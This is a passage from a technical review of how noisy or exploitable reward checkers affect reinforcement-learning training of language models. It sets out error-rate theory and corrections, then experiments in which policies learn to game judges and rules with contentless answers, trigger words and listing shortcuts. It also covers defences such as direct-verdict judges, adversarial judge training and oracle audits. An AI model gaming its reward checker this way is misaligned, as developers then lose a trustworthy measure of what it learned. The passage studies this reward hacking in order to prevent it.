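Statisticians call this quantity Youden's index, or J. It is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that accepts correct and wrong responses equally often. GRPO subtracts the group mean, which doesn't affect the difference, and then divides by the standard deviation s, so the average gap in advantage between correct and wrong responses is J/s. In the table, the checker that rejects one of three correct responses has a J of 0.67, and s is 0.433, which gives a gap of 1.54. This matches the average advantages in the table, which are +0.96 for correct responses and −0.58 for wrong ones.

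Gupta and Joshi cite error rates for MATH-500 from Cai and colleagues that give a J of about 0.90 for the rule (1 − 0 − 0.104) and 0.50 for the judge (1 − 0.336 − 0.162). The second figure is probably far too high. J requires α to be a share of the wrong responses and β a share of the correct ones, but Cai and colleagues give these percentages as shares of all 500 problems. Their judge made 249 mistakes in 500 verdicts. If 200 responses were correct, it rejected 40.5% of those and accepted 56% of the other 300, so J is 0.035. No other split gives the judge a J above about 0.04. The paper also seems to swap the names of the two errors in this passage, but that doesn't change this maximum. If the counts are right, the judge was hardly better than chance on these responses. With the same split, J for the rule is 0.74.

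### Positive, zero and negative J

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how random errors affect a whole training run. In their simplest model, the policy answers a question either correctly or wrongly, and p is the probability of a wrong answer. Under GRPO, p changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η × (J / s) × p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate. Everything on the right except J and the minus sign is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is positive, p falls towards 0 and the policy learns. If J is zero, p has no tendency to rise or fall. If J is negative, p rises towards 1 because the checker rewards wrong responses more often than correct ones.

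In this model, a checker with a J of 0.5 slows learning but doesn't change where the policy ends up. Rad and colleagues estimate that training would take about twice as many steps. Their estimate is approximate because s also depends on the error rates.

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems. Unit tests gave the true verdicts, and a program flipped some of them at random. The last column gives the share of 594 other problems that the policy solved at the first attempt, averaged over five runs. The policy solved 12.8% before training.

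| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The results support the prediction about direction. They don't show that noisy runs eventually catch up, because those runs were still behind when training stopped after 1,410 updates. With a penalty for drifting from the starting model, the theory predicts that they won't catch up. The policy settles where the reward and the penalty balance, so a weaker reward signal leaves it closer to the starting model. Rad and colleagues trained without this penalty.

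The two runs with a J of 0.3 differ by 1.4 points, and the one with only false positives did worse. Rad and colleagues point to their formulas for the end of training, but those formulas favour the checker with only false positives. The standard deviation of the rewards, s, is a better explanation. About 130 of every 1,000 early responses are correct. The checker with only false negatives accepts 39 of these and no wrong responses, so s is 0.19 and J/s is about 1.55. The checker with only false positives accepts all 130 along with 609 wrong responses, so s is 0.44 and J/s is about 0.68.

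In groups of eight, the difference is smaller, roughly 0.75 against 0.60, because about 73% of groups contain no accepted response when the checker makes only false negatives. At equal J, false positives do more harm than false negatives mainly on questions that the policy usually gets wrong. By the same arithmetic, the reverse is true once the policy answers most questions correctly.

### Correcting for known error rates

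If a developer knows α and β, it should be possible to adjust training for them. Cai and colleagues derived two ways of doing so. The backward correction replaces the reward r with

r′ = (r − α) / (1 − α − β)

If a checker accepts 10% of wrong responses (α = 0.1) and rejects 20% of correct ones (β = 0.2), the corrected reward is 1.29 for an accepted response and −0.14 for a rejected one. Correct responses then average 1 and wrong ones average 0, as with a perfect checker. But the correction only shifts and rescales the rewards, so GRPO cancels it when it subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. Gupta and Joshi note that the correction therefore has to come after this step. Even then, dividing by J = 1 − α − β magnifies random variation when J is small.

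The forward correction gives each accepted response a weight of β and each rejected one a weight of β − 1, here 0.2 and −0.8, without dividing by J. The average weight is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 for a correct response and 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7, or −J, for a wrong one. On average, the update therefore makes wrong responses less likely, and correct ones become more likely because the probabilities of all responses add up to 1.

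This method needs only β, which Cai and colleagues estimate during training by sending a random sample of the rule's rejections to the judge TinyV. Suppose the rule accepts 340 responses and rejects 660, and the judge finds 6 correct responses in a sample of 66 rejections. That suggests 60 false negatives among all 660 rejections, so the estimate of β is 60 / (60 + 340), or 15%. If the judge also accepted 12 of the 60 wrong responses in the sample, the estimate would rise to 35%. In the researchers' tests, moderate errors in this estimate did little harm.

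The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks, in per cent, after training on DeepScaleR questions. TinyV is the judge throughout.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.3 | 25.7 | 25.2 |
| Judge alone | 27.0 | 32.1 | 29.6 |
| Rule alone | 31.6 | 39.7 | 41.1 |
| Rule, then judge | 30.1 | 40.1 | 39.3 |
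| Rule with forward correction | 33.7 | 42.5 | 43.1 |

The forward correction raised the rule's results by 2.0 to 2.8 points. Cai and colleagues describe the ordinary rule-then-judge cascade as a modest but reliable improvement, yet it lowered the average for two of the three models. This weakens the case for cascades, which gained about two points in experiments by Huang and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues. A judge that accepts many wrong answers would explain the loss, and the judge's poor results when used alone support this explanation.

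### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

Both the theory and the corrections assume that the chance of a mistake depends only on whether the response is correct. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call such mistakes random in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They distinguish these from systematic errors, which depend on the question or on what the response contains, such as when a checker always rejects answers followed by a full stop.

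If a checker's errors are systematic, J can change as the policy learns. For example, a checker might accept every response that opens with a certain word but otherwise make no errors. If 1% of wrong responses open with that word at first, J starts at 0.99. If training makes every response open with it, the checker accepts all wrong responses and J falls to 0.

Egashira and colleagues added errors of both kinds to an otherwise perfect checker. The task was to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, so a program could compute the true answer to every question. This gave them a trusted grade, the oracle reward, which they recorded alongside the training reward. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Each step used four responses to each of 64 new questions.

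The table gives the accuracy of the trained policies on 500 further questions, in per cent. Before training, Qwen scored 20.6% and OLMo 16.2%.

| Planted error | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accept half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Reject half of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Reject correct answers that use a common formula layout | 85.2 | 93.0 |
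| Accept answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accept any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accept any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Egashira and colleagues report that with random errors or systematic false negatives, the policy learns more slowly but ends up near the score it would have reached with a perfect checker. This was true of most of the runs, but OLMo was still 13.5 points behind when the checker rejected half of its correct answers. Systematic false negatives did little damage because the policy could avoid them. When the checker rejected correct answers that used a particular layout, the policy stopped using that layout and then learned normally.

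Even a checker designed to reject every answer in English only delayed learning. At first, it rejected almost every correct answer, but the few responses it accepted were all correct. Qwen then learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo inserted repetitive English words that caused the language detector to misidentify the language.

The 10% tolerance and the word "Certainly" caused a plateau. With the tolerance, the false-positive rate reached nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every response then earned a reward of 1, so the advantages were zero and learning stopped. With "Certainly", Qwen could still do the arithmetic, but the reward no longer trained it to do so reliably. It scored only 64.3% on a single attempt but solved 90.0% of the questions at least once in 16 attempts, close to the 91.0% it reached after training with a perfect checker.

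With "python", accuracy collapsed. The policies wrote something like a Python program, which nothing executed, and then gave an arbitrary number as its output, instead of inserting the word into a normal solution. With 16 attempts per question, Qwen solved 4.0% of the questions, down from 86.2% before training.

### Why one trigger is worse than another

To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues defined a trigger's conditional advantage as the average advantage, calculated from the oracle reward, of the responses that contain the trigger. It is positive when those responses are better than average and negative when they are worse. The researchers then trained OLMo about 60 times, each time with a checker that accepted any response containing a particular three-word phrase. Four of the phrases show the pattern.

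| Phrase | Share of responses before training | Conditional advantage | Final oracle reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

The phrases with positive values are ones that normally appear in worked solutions, so the policy used them in mostly correct solutions and its accuracy levelled off. "Reason step by" came from the prompt, and the policy learned to repeat the prompt without answering. "Let me verify" had a similar conditional advantage but was rarer, and the policy stopped using it as it learned to answer correctly. Each result comes from a single run, so the boundary between a rare trigger and a common one is uncertain.

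A low initial error rate therefore doesn't guarantee a good policy. In another test, Egashira and colleagues halved the range of wrong answers that the checker accepted by allowing errors on only one side of the true value. This raised the checker's initial J but produced worse policies, especially with OLMo. The policies probably learned to overestimate or underestimate consistently.

The effect of a checker's errors also depends on the starting model. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so that trigger had no effect on it. But the model was already good at producing nearly correct answers, and training collapsed at every numerical tolerance the researchers tried except 0.0001, where accuracy stayed flat. Xin's rule-based cascade also uses a tolerance of 0.0001, but this tolerance is harmless for whole-number answers below 10,000, so its effect on real mathematics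 questions could be much smaller.

Using an accurate checker at every tenth step meant that most runs that would otherwise have plateaued were only delayed. Preventing the "python" collapse required an accurate checker at every second step. The policies usually kept writing the trigger but learned to combine it with correct working. The trigger also has to work reliably for a policy to learn to exploit it, which didn't happen when "python" earned a false acceptance only half the time.

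These experiments use an artificial task and errors that the researchers designed, so they don't show how often real checkers contain such triggers. The same patterns appeared with other random seeds, other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

### Why studies of noisy rewards disagree

Two papers from 2026 appear to reach opposite conclusions about imperfect rewards, but they study different errors. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, with a reward equal to the share of unit tests that a response passed. In their main experiment, each time a problem came up, they chose at random whether to swap passes and failures in the test results for the whole group of responses to it.

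When Plesner and colleagues inverted up to 20% of groups, the average reward on 90 other problems late in training was within 1 point of the clean run's 89.0%. It was 2.0 points below the clean run at 30% and dropped substantially at 40% and above. These figures are uncertain; at 20%, the 95% confidence interval ranges from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The researchers say their results don't establish a general limit on how much noise training can tolerate.

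Inverting the rewards in a group reverses the sign of every advantage. In the coin example, the correct responses would get −1.29 and the wrong ones +0.77. If a group is inverted with probability q, a response whose advantage would otherwise be A gets (1 − q)A − qA, or (1 − 2q)A, on average. When q is 20%, the average advantage keeps its sign and 60% of its size. J is also 0.6, because both error rates are 20%.

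Errors in single responses did more damage than errors in whole groups. With a 10% chance of inverted test results, the best score fell from 90.0% to 86.4% when each response was inverted independently, and to 89.1% when whole groups were inverted together. Groups where every response is correct may explain the difference. Inverting the whole group leaves all the rewards equal, so the advantages remain zero. Inverting one response out of eight gives it an advantage of −2.65 and the others +0.38, so the policy becomes less likely to write a correct program. J is 0.8 for both kinds of error, so it doesn't capture this difference.

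Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with judges that read the code and predicted whether it would pass. The policy reached 87.1% when trained with a 30-billion-parameter judge but only 70.4% with a 4-billion-parameter judge, so not every imperfect checker in this study was good enough. Each figure comes from one run.

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DeepScaleR questions with wrong reference answers, using Math-Verify as the checker. They took the references from the model's own wrong answers and removed any that weren't clearly wrong. The trained model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than it did when trained with correct references. Gupta and Joshi report that average accuracy over five benchmarks was 1.5 points lower when 10% of the references were wrong and 9.8 points lower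 when all of them were.

Calculating J separately for each question helps to reconcile the two papers. If the reference is wrong, the checker rejects every correct response, so β is 1 and J equals −α. Here α is the share of wrong responses that match the reference, which is above zero because the model tends to make the same mistake. J is therefore negative on every such question, even if its average over the dataset is high. The error is also the same each time the question comes up, so it can't average out as the errors do in Plesner and colleagues' experiment.

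However, the theory is too simple to predict the size of the damage. It predicts collapse when every reference answer is wrong, but the policy trained that way still did better on a single attempt than it had before training. Its accuracy was no better than after training with a reward for any boxed answer, so it may mainly have learned to format its answers correctly. With several attempts per question, it solved fewer problems than it had before training.

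Neither of Cai and colleagues' corrections is designed for this kind of error, because a single average error rate can't identify which questions have wrong references. Zhu and Kang tried the forward correction and several other modified algorithms with half the references wrong. None did better than ordinary GRPO, which scored more than 3 points below training on correct data. Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction failed even with the true error rates.

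Real mistakes by human annotators are also harmful. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a collection of questions paired with database queries, and corrected 372 of them. Training on the uncorrected examples gave 5% to 12% lower accuracy, depending on the model.

The same calculation shows how rules and judges can fail on a single question even when the reference is correct. If a rule rejects every response to a question with an awkward reference, α is 0, β is 1 and J is 0, so the policy learns nothing from the question, right or wrong. If a judge regularly accepts a particular wrong answer and rejects some correct ones, J can be negative, and training then makes the wrong answer more common. An average error rate doesn't distinguish these cases.

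### Why random rewards sometimes help

Gupta and Joshi report that Shao and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Random rewards should teach the policy nothing, because a checker that accepts answers at random has a J of 0. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME.

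Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, GRPO's limit on how far one update can change the probability of a word. With a limit of 20%, clipping applies once an update has raised a word's probability from 0.01 to 0.012. A word with a probability of 0.9 can fall to its lower limit of 0.72 but can't reach its upper limit of 1.08, because no probability can exceed 1. The limit therefore blocks some decreases in the probability of likely words but no increases. Under random rewards, this favours whatever the model already tends to write. For Qwen2.5-Math, that includes reasoning in the style of computer code, which seems to help it with mathematics.

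Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test questions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results in reinforcement learning to data contamination. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. They also report that only correct rewards gave stable gains on an uncontaminated test. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that RLVR can activate shortcuts based on memorised material. Contamination would explain why the gains shrank on the 2025 AIME, which is newer than the model.

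But contamination may not be the whole explanation. Gupta and Joshi cite researchers who found gains in models outside the Qwen family. Those researchers calculated that the bias from clipping was too small to act as a learning signal, and they attributed the gains to the strength of the starting model. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change how varied the policy's outputs are. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), researchers trained a version of OLMo-2 with random rewards on sequences of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the tokens followed an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The prompt therefore affects what the model learns even when the reward contains no information.

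The explanations are compatible, and the studies differ in their models, prompts and clipping, so it is unclear how much each explanation contributes. Contamination has the most direct evidence on MATH-500, but it can't easily explain the experiment with random tokens.

A rise in Qwen2.5-Math's score on MATH-500 is poor evidence that a checker works, because random rewards can also raise it. Cai and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 52.0% to 62.5% by training it with the judge alone, but Shao and colleagues obtained about twice that gain with random rewards. The comparison is rough because the two set-ups differ. Showing whether the judge's verdicts contributed anything would require a run with random rewards in the same set-up as the judge.

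## When does a policy learn to exploit its judge, and what prevents it?

In controlled tasks, policies learned to trigger errors that researchers had planted in a checker. Huang and colleagues also saw a policy learn to exploit a judge that had no planted errors and whose accuracy they had just improved.

### How a more accurate judge led to a collapse

Huang and colleagues had fine-tuned this judge, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, on a selection of its own verdicts. On mathematics answers that Math-Verify had not accepted, the judge's average precision rose from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62%. They then placed it after Math-Verify in a cascade and used the cascade to train Qwen2.5-7B on DeepscaleR questions.

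GPT-4o graded the policy's answers to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint to provide an oracle reward. The oracle reward stayed close to the training reward for about 450 updates. Then the training reward jumped, the oracle reward fell steeply, and the benchmark scores collapsed.

The policy had stopped solving the problems. Most of the answers that exploited the judge had no mathematical content. In one published example, the judge's written reasoning treats a nearly empty answer as if it contained the reference answer, then concludes that the two are equal. Math-Verify did not stop these answers, because the cascade passed them on to the judge.

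The same judge failed on two other datasets. The table gives test scores in per cent. Scores in the first two rows are averages over six mathematics benchmarks, and those in the third are from GPQA-Diamond.

| Training questions | Rule alone | With general-verifier | With the fine-tuned judge | Rewards part after about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepscaleR | 55.0 | 57.0 | 55.6 | 450 updates |
| Skywork-OR1 | 58.7 | 60.6 | 55.5 | 400 updates |
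| WebInstruct-Verified | 41.4 | 45.0 | 35.9 | 200 updates |

On DeepscaleR, the untrained version of the judge gave the best result, 57.3%. The 55.6% score comes from the best checkpoint of the collapsed run, so it doesn't reflect the collapse. On Skywork-OR1, even the best checkpoint scored 3.2 points below the policy trained with the rule alone. On WebInstruct-Verified, the policy ended up slightly below the 36.4% it had scored before training.

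### Why accuracy did not protect the judge

Tests of a judge's accuracy use ordinary responses, hardly any of which are empty or meaningless. A judge can therefore become better at comparing real answers and worse at rejecting answers without content. Huang and colleagues tested rejection separately by pairing 471 questions with 13 kinds of answer that contained no solution.

| Judge | Contentless answers accepted | Training runs | Runs with exploitation |
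|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned reasoning judge (1.5 billion) | 18.8% | 3 | 3 |
| Untrained reasoning judge (1.5 billion) | 12.3% | 1 | 0 |
| general-verifier (1.5 billion) | 7.7% | 3 | 0 |
| xVerify, direct-verdict (3 billion) | 0.4% | 1 | 0 |

Other judges have this problem too. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that judges from several model families accepted answers without content, at rates that varied widely with the model and the prompt. A larger judge isn't reliably safer. In Huang and colleagues' test, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 1.2% of the answers without content, but the mathematics version of the same size accepted 12.0%.

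It is unclear why fine-tuning made the reasoning judge more vulnerable, but the prompt may be part of the reason. Huang and colleagues showed the question to their fine-tuned judge but not to the untrained one, and Zhao and colleagues found that judges accept far fewer answers with no content when the prompt leaves out the question.

A judge's vulnerability alone doesn't explain which runs failed. The untrained judge accepted 12.3% of the contentless answers, but the policy never exploited it. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policy was too weak to find the judge's flaws. Later experiments offer a more precise explanation.

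### What a policy needs in order to exploit a judge

A policy can exploit a judge only if the judge's mistakes depend on something the policy can write. Gupta and Joshi describe a contrasting case from programming, in which incomplete unit tests accepted some wrong programs. These mistakes raised the training reward by 8.4 points, but accuracy on new problems hardly changed and the false positives did not increase over 800 updates. Each gap in the tests was specific to one problem, so the policy couldn't learn an exploit that worked on all of them. A contentless answer that a judge accepts for most questions is much more useful to a policy, because the policy can reuse it every time.

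The policy also has to write such answers often enough for training to reinforce them. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, measure this with a quantity they call exposure:

E = N × p × f

Here N is the number of responses per update, p is the share of responses in which the policy writes a given kind of contentless answer, and f is the share of those answers that the judge accepts. If N is 256, p is 1%, and f is 60%, then E is about 1.5 rewarded responses per update.

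Lyu and colleagues tested whether exposure predicts exploitation by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model in 36 runs with seven judges. The model almost never wrote contentless answers on its own, so in most runs they first fine-tuned it on 2,000 examples, after replacing about a quarter of them with such answers. They varied how often each of 14 kinds of contentless answer appeared, so that the kinds the policy wrote most often were not always the ones the judge accepted most often.

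The policy exploited its judge in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, it first exploited the kind of answer with the highest exposure. The kind that the judge accepted most often came first in only 6. The policy never exploited a kind with an exposure below 1.9. Exposure also predicted the timing, and doubling it roughly halved the number of updates before exploitation began.

These results help explain Huang and colleagues' runs, since Lyu and colleagues used the same fine-tuned judge and its untrained version. On hard questions, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the untrained one in one of three. The starting policies were the same for both judges, so the difference came from the judges and their prompts. The fine-tuned judge again did better on the usual measure, accuracy on ordinary answers, scoring 97.9% against the untrained judge's 93.3%.

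Without the added examples, the policy wrote only 5 contentless answers among the 76,800 responses scored by the fine-tuned judge, and it did not learn to exploit the judge in 300 updates. Huang and colleagues sampled 8,192 responses per update, or about 3.7 million by update 450. At the same rate, their policy would have written about 240 contentless answers by then. That may have been enough to start exploitation, which began after 234 to 804 rewarded responses in the runs of Lyu and colleagues. The comparison is rough, since the policies differ and each response has less influence in a larger batch, but it suggests that a policy may not exploit a weakness in a short, small-scale trial even if it would in a full run.

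Developers may also introduce such habits by accident when they train a policy on text written by another model. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which 1.2% of the examples copied from another model contained reward hacking. Two of the six models trained on them began to hack within 100 updates of reinforcement learning. In six of Lyu and colleagues' runs, contentless answers made up only 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and all six runs showed exploitation.

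### When cheating pays better than trying

Writing a contentless answer also has to pay better than an honest attempt. GRPO's advantages are relative, so an answer that the judge often accepts can still lose. If q is the share of all responses that the judge accepts, a contentless answer accepted with probability f has an average advantage of about

(f − q) / √(q(1 − q))

Suppose f is 60%. On hard questions, where the judge accepts 20% of responses overall, the contentless answer's average advantage is 0.4 / 0.4, or +1.0. On easy questions, where the judge accepts 65%, it is −0.05 / 0.48, or about −0.1. Training therefore makes the contentless answer more common on hard questions and slightly less common on easy ones.

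Lyu and colleagues compared 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the questions. The starting model solved the hard questions once or twice in eight attempts and the easy ones five to seven times. The policy exploited the judge in seven of the 12 runs on hard questions and in none of the runs on easy ones. The two sets of questions came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause. In another run, the researchers expected the policy to exploit a kind of answer that the judge accepted 30% of the time, but it didn't, probably because the judge was already accepting 26% of all responses.

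A judge is most useful on hard questions, where rule-based checks miss more correct answers. But the policy's attempts to solve these questions usually fail, so they are also where exploiting the judge can increase its reward the most.

All these experiments used one small policy and short mathematics answers. Answers with no content are only the simplest kind of exploit. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that weaker judges may also accept very long wrong answers when a policy is trained on factual questions. Policies also exploit judges that score responses by rubrics.

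### Policies exploit rules too

A policy can exploit even a rule-based checker, which has no reasoning to mislead, if the checker tests something easier than the task the developer intended. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied puzzles about trains. The policy sees a set of trains with their properties and directions, and must state a general rule, such as "trains with a red car go east". The checker applies the policy's rule to the same trains and tests only whether it gives the right directions. A policy can therefore pass by listing each train's direction without finding a general rule.

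Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on these puzzles for about 500 updates. One copy had the ordinary checker, and the other had a stricter one that renamed the trains before applying the policy's rule. A real rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of train names fails.

With the ordinary checker, the training reward and the stricter reward rose together until about update 250. The training reward then kept rising while the stricter reward levelled off, and by the end the gap between them was about 3.5 points out of 10. With the stricter checker, the gap stayed near zero. The result comes from one pair of runs on one type of puzzle, but the runs differed only in the checker.

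Longer training may make such shortcuts more likely. Helff and colleagues found no shortcuts in 1,000 puzzles answered by the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3, but 13 in those answered by OLMo 3.1, which was trained with more reinforcement learning in the same set-up.

A rule that compares a final answer with a reference is much harder to exploit, because the reference answer is what the developer wants. Rules that check instruction following are easier to exploit, since a response can satisfy a word limit and still ignore the request. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes earlier work that added a reward model or a judge to such rules to discourage exploitation, which required extra memory and computation.

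### Direct verdicts

Huang and colleagues recommend direct-verdict judges. When they added the 3-billion-parameter xVerify to Math-Verify, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of the oracle reward throughout the run, and the policy's AIME score was highest at the end, at update 550.

A single run without collapse is weak evidence that a judge is safe. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, a policy collapsed in only 5 of 10 otherwise identical runs with the same judge. The xVerify run also ended only 100 updates after the point where the fine-tuned judge had failed on the same data.

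Lyu and colleagues provide stronger evidence. They used the smallest xVerify model, with 0.5 billion parameters, to judge policies that already wrote contentless answers, and the policies did not learn to exploit it in any of the six runs. The judge accepted each of the 14 kinds of contentless answer on at most 0.4% of the questions. Even if a policy wrote one kind in 5% of its responses, exposure would be only 256 × 0.05 × 0.004, or about 0.05.

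Judges that give a verdict without reasoning first have therefore passed a test inside training, but skipping the reasoning may not be what protects them. Huang and colleagues argue that a misleading answer can steer a judge's reasoning. Separately, they argue that training a judge to choose between correct and incorrect teaches it to ignore superficial features. Zhao and colleagues found that general models also accepted contentless answers when they gave only a verdict. Asking for reasoning first reduced the problem in some cases and made it worse in others.

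xVerify's resistance therefore more likely comes mainly from its training on correct and incorrect responses from many models. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to train the same model twice on the same examples, once to reason and once to answer directly. Resistant judges may also be too strict, as xVerify rejected many correct mathematics answers in the tests by Li and colleagues.

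### Training the judge to reject empty answers

Zhao and colleagues trained a new 7-billion-parameter judge on the 160,000 examples that Su and colleagues had used to train theirs, plus 20,000 truncated responses with almost no content, all labelled wrong. The table shows the share of contentless answers that each judge accepted, averaged over ten such answers and five test sets. None of the ten answers appeared in the added examples.

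| Judge (7 billion parameters) | Contentless answers accepted |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, untrained | 12.6% |
| Trained on the original examples | 1.1% |
| Trained with the added examples | 0.1% |

The extra examples did little harm to ordinary judging. The new judge was 94.5% accurate on Yan and colleagues' standard set, down from 95.0% for the judge trained on the original examples. Most of the improvement came from the original examples, which shows that fine-tuning doesn't always make a judge easier to fool. Those examples taught the judge to give a direct verdict on right and wrong responses, whereas Huang and colleagues taught theirs to imitate written reasoning.

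Zhao and colleagues tested this defence only offline, on fixed answers. Gupta and Joshi cite researchers who tested a similar defence during training. They fine-tuned a judge on answers known to fool it, which cut the average number of false positives per run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight of the collapses they had seen on two datasets. However, a new search found other answers that the improved judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time. At 31%, a policy in Lyu and colleagues' set-up would reach an exposure of 1.9 by writing such an answer in about 2.4% of its responses. The researchers cited by Gupta and Joshi tested only one combination of policy and judge.

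A developer could instead add a rule that rejects a known exploit before the judge sees it. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the first kind of answer that a policy had exploited, the policy switched to another kind after a delay of only 10 or 20 updates. Blocking the kind that the judge most often accepted made no difference if the policy was exploiting a different one.

Newer judges have fewer weaknesses, but a policy may need only one to exploit them. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model from 2026, rejected nearly all the contentless answers tested by Lyu and colleagues but accepted one of them on 84.7% of questions. A policy that wrote that answer in 1% of its responses would have an exposure of about 2.2. Qwen3.8-27B accepted each of the answers on at most 1.5% of questions, so Lyu and colleagues predicted that their policies couldn't exploit it and did not train against it.

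### Updating the judge during training

If the judge is fixed, the policy can keep learning to exploit the same weaknesses throughout training. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) therefore updates the judge after each policy update. Its judge, VerifyRM, is a direct-verdict classifier that takes the question, the reference answer and the response as input and outputs a score between 0 and 1 without generating any text.

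Each update of the judge needs one correct and one incorrect response to the same question. For the correct one, the method picks a response that a rule has accepted, since rules rarely accept wrong answers. Another language model then rewrites this response so that it ends in a wrong answer, and the rule confirms that the new answer doesn't match the reference. The judge learns by reducing

L = −log σ(R₊ − R₋)

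R₊ and R₋ are the judge's raw scores for the correct and the incorrect response, and σ converts their difference into a number between 0 and 1. If the judge gives both responses the same score, the loss L is 0.69. If it scores the correct response 3 points higher, L falls to 0.05. The judge keeps training on responses in the policy's current style.

Hong and colleagues tested the method during training. They report less reward hacking than with a fixed judge, and a gain of 0.54 points in average accuracy for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. A gain that small could easily be due to chance, so the case for the method depends mainly on whether it prevents collapse.

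This method might not stop the exploits that Huang and colleagues saw. Its incorrect examples are complete solutions with a wrong ending, so the judge never trains on the contentless answers that a policy might use to fool it. If none of the policy's responses to a question passes the rule, the method has no correct example and skips the update. The judge would therefore stop learning if the policy switched entirely to contentless answers. The method also needs a rule that recognises at least some correct answers, which makes it hard to use for free-text explanations.

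### Oracle audits

Huang and colleagues used their oracle reward during training only to monitor the run. Developers can use an audit like theirs to decide when to stop, and it needs only 1,000 graded responses per checkpoint, but it can't repair the policy. The results on Skywork-OR1 suggest that stopping when the training and oracle rewards visibly diverge may be too late, since even the best checkpoint of that run was worse than training with the rule alone.

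An audit also fails if the oracle wrongly accepts the same answers as the judge. GPT-4o detected the collapse in Huang and colleagues' runs, but Zhao and colleagues found that it also accepts some answers without content. An oracle from a different model family, with a different prompt, is less likely to share the judge's weaknesses. People could also read a small sample of the responses with the highest rewards, which would quickly reveal answers without content.

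Some warning signs are visible without an oracle. In a collapsed run that Zhao and colleagues describe, the average response shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. But a policy can also fool a judge with long, meaningless answers, so response length alone isn't a reliable sign.

Besides auditing the judge, the oracle can supply rewards for training. In the experiments with planted errors, this prevented the worst collapse only when the accurate checker supplied the rewards at every second update. Using a large model as the oracle that often would remove much of the saving from using a small judge.

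### A limit on drift

A policy that writes only contentless answers has drifted far from its starting model, so a penalty for drift should discourage exploitation. Zhao and colleagues measured a sharp rise in drift as their run collapsed. Huang and colleagues trained without this penalty, as did Lyu and colleagues. Hong and colleagues used one together with an updated judge. None of these studies compares the same judge with and without the penalty, so the evidence that it prevents exploitation is indirect.

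Theory suggests that the penalty helps on some questions more than others. In a simple version of the training objective, without GRPO's rescaling, the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each response by

exp(r / β)

and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Here r is the reward and β is the weight of the penalty. Suppose that the starting model answers a question correctly once in 1,000 attempts and writes a contentless answer once in 10,000, and that the judge always accepts both. The table gives the shares of responses under the best policy.

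| Penalty weight β | Correct | Contentless but accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 87% | 9% | 4% |
| 0.2 | 13% | 1% | 86% |

Under either penalty, correct answers remain ten times as common as contentless ones. The stronger penalty nearly eliminates contentless answers, but it also prevents most of the honest learning. If the starting model never solves the question, contentless answers make up 69% of the best policy's responses under the weaker penalty. A real policy uses the same parameters for every question, so a habit it learns on questions it can't solve may spread to questions it can solve.

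## How do rubrics and answer probabilities compare with a judge that has a reference answer?

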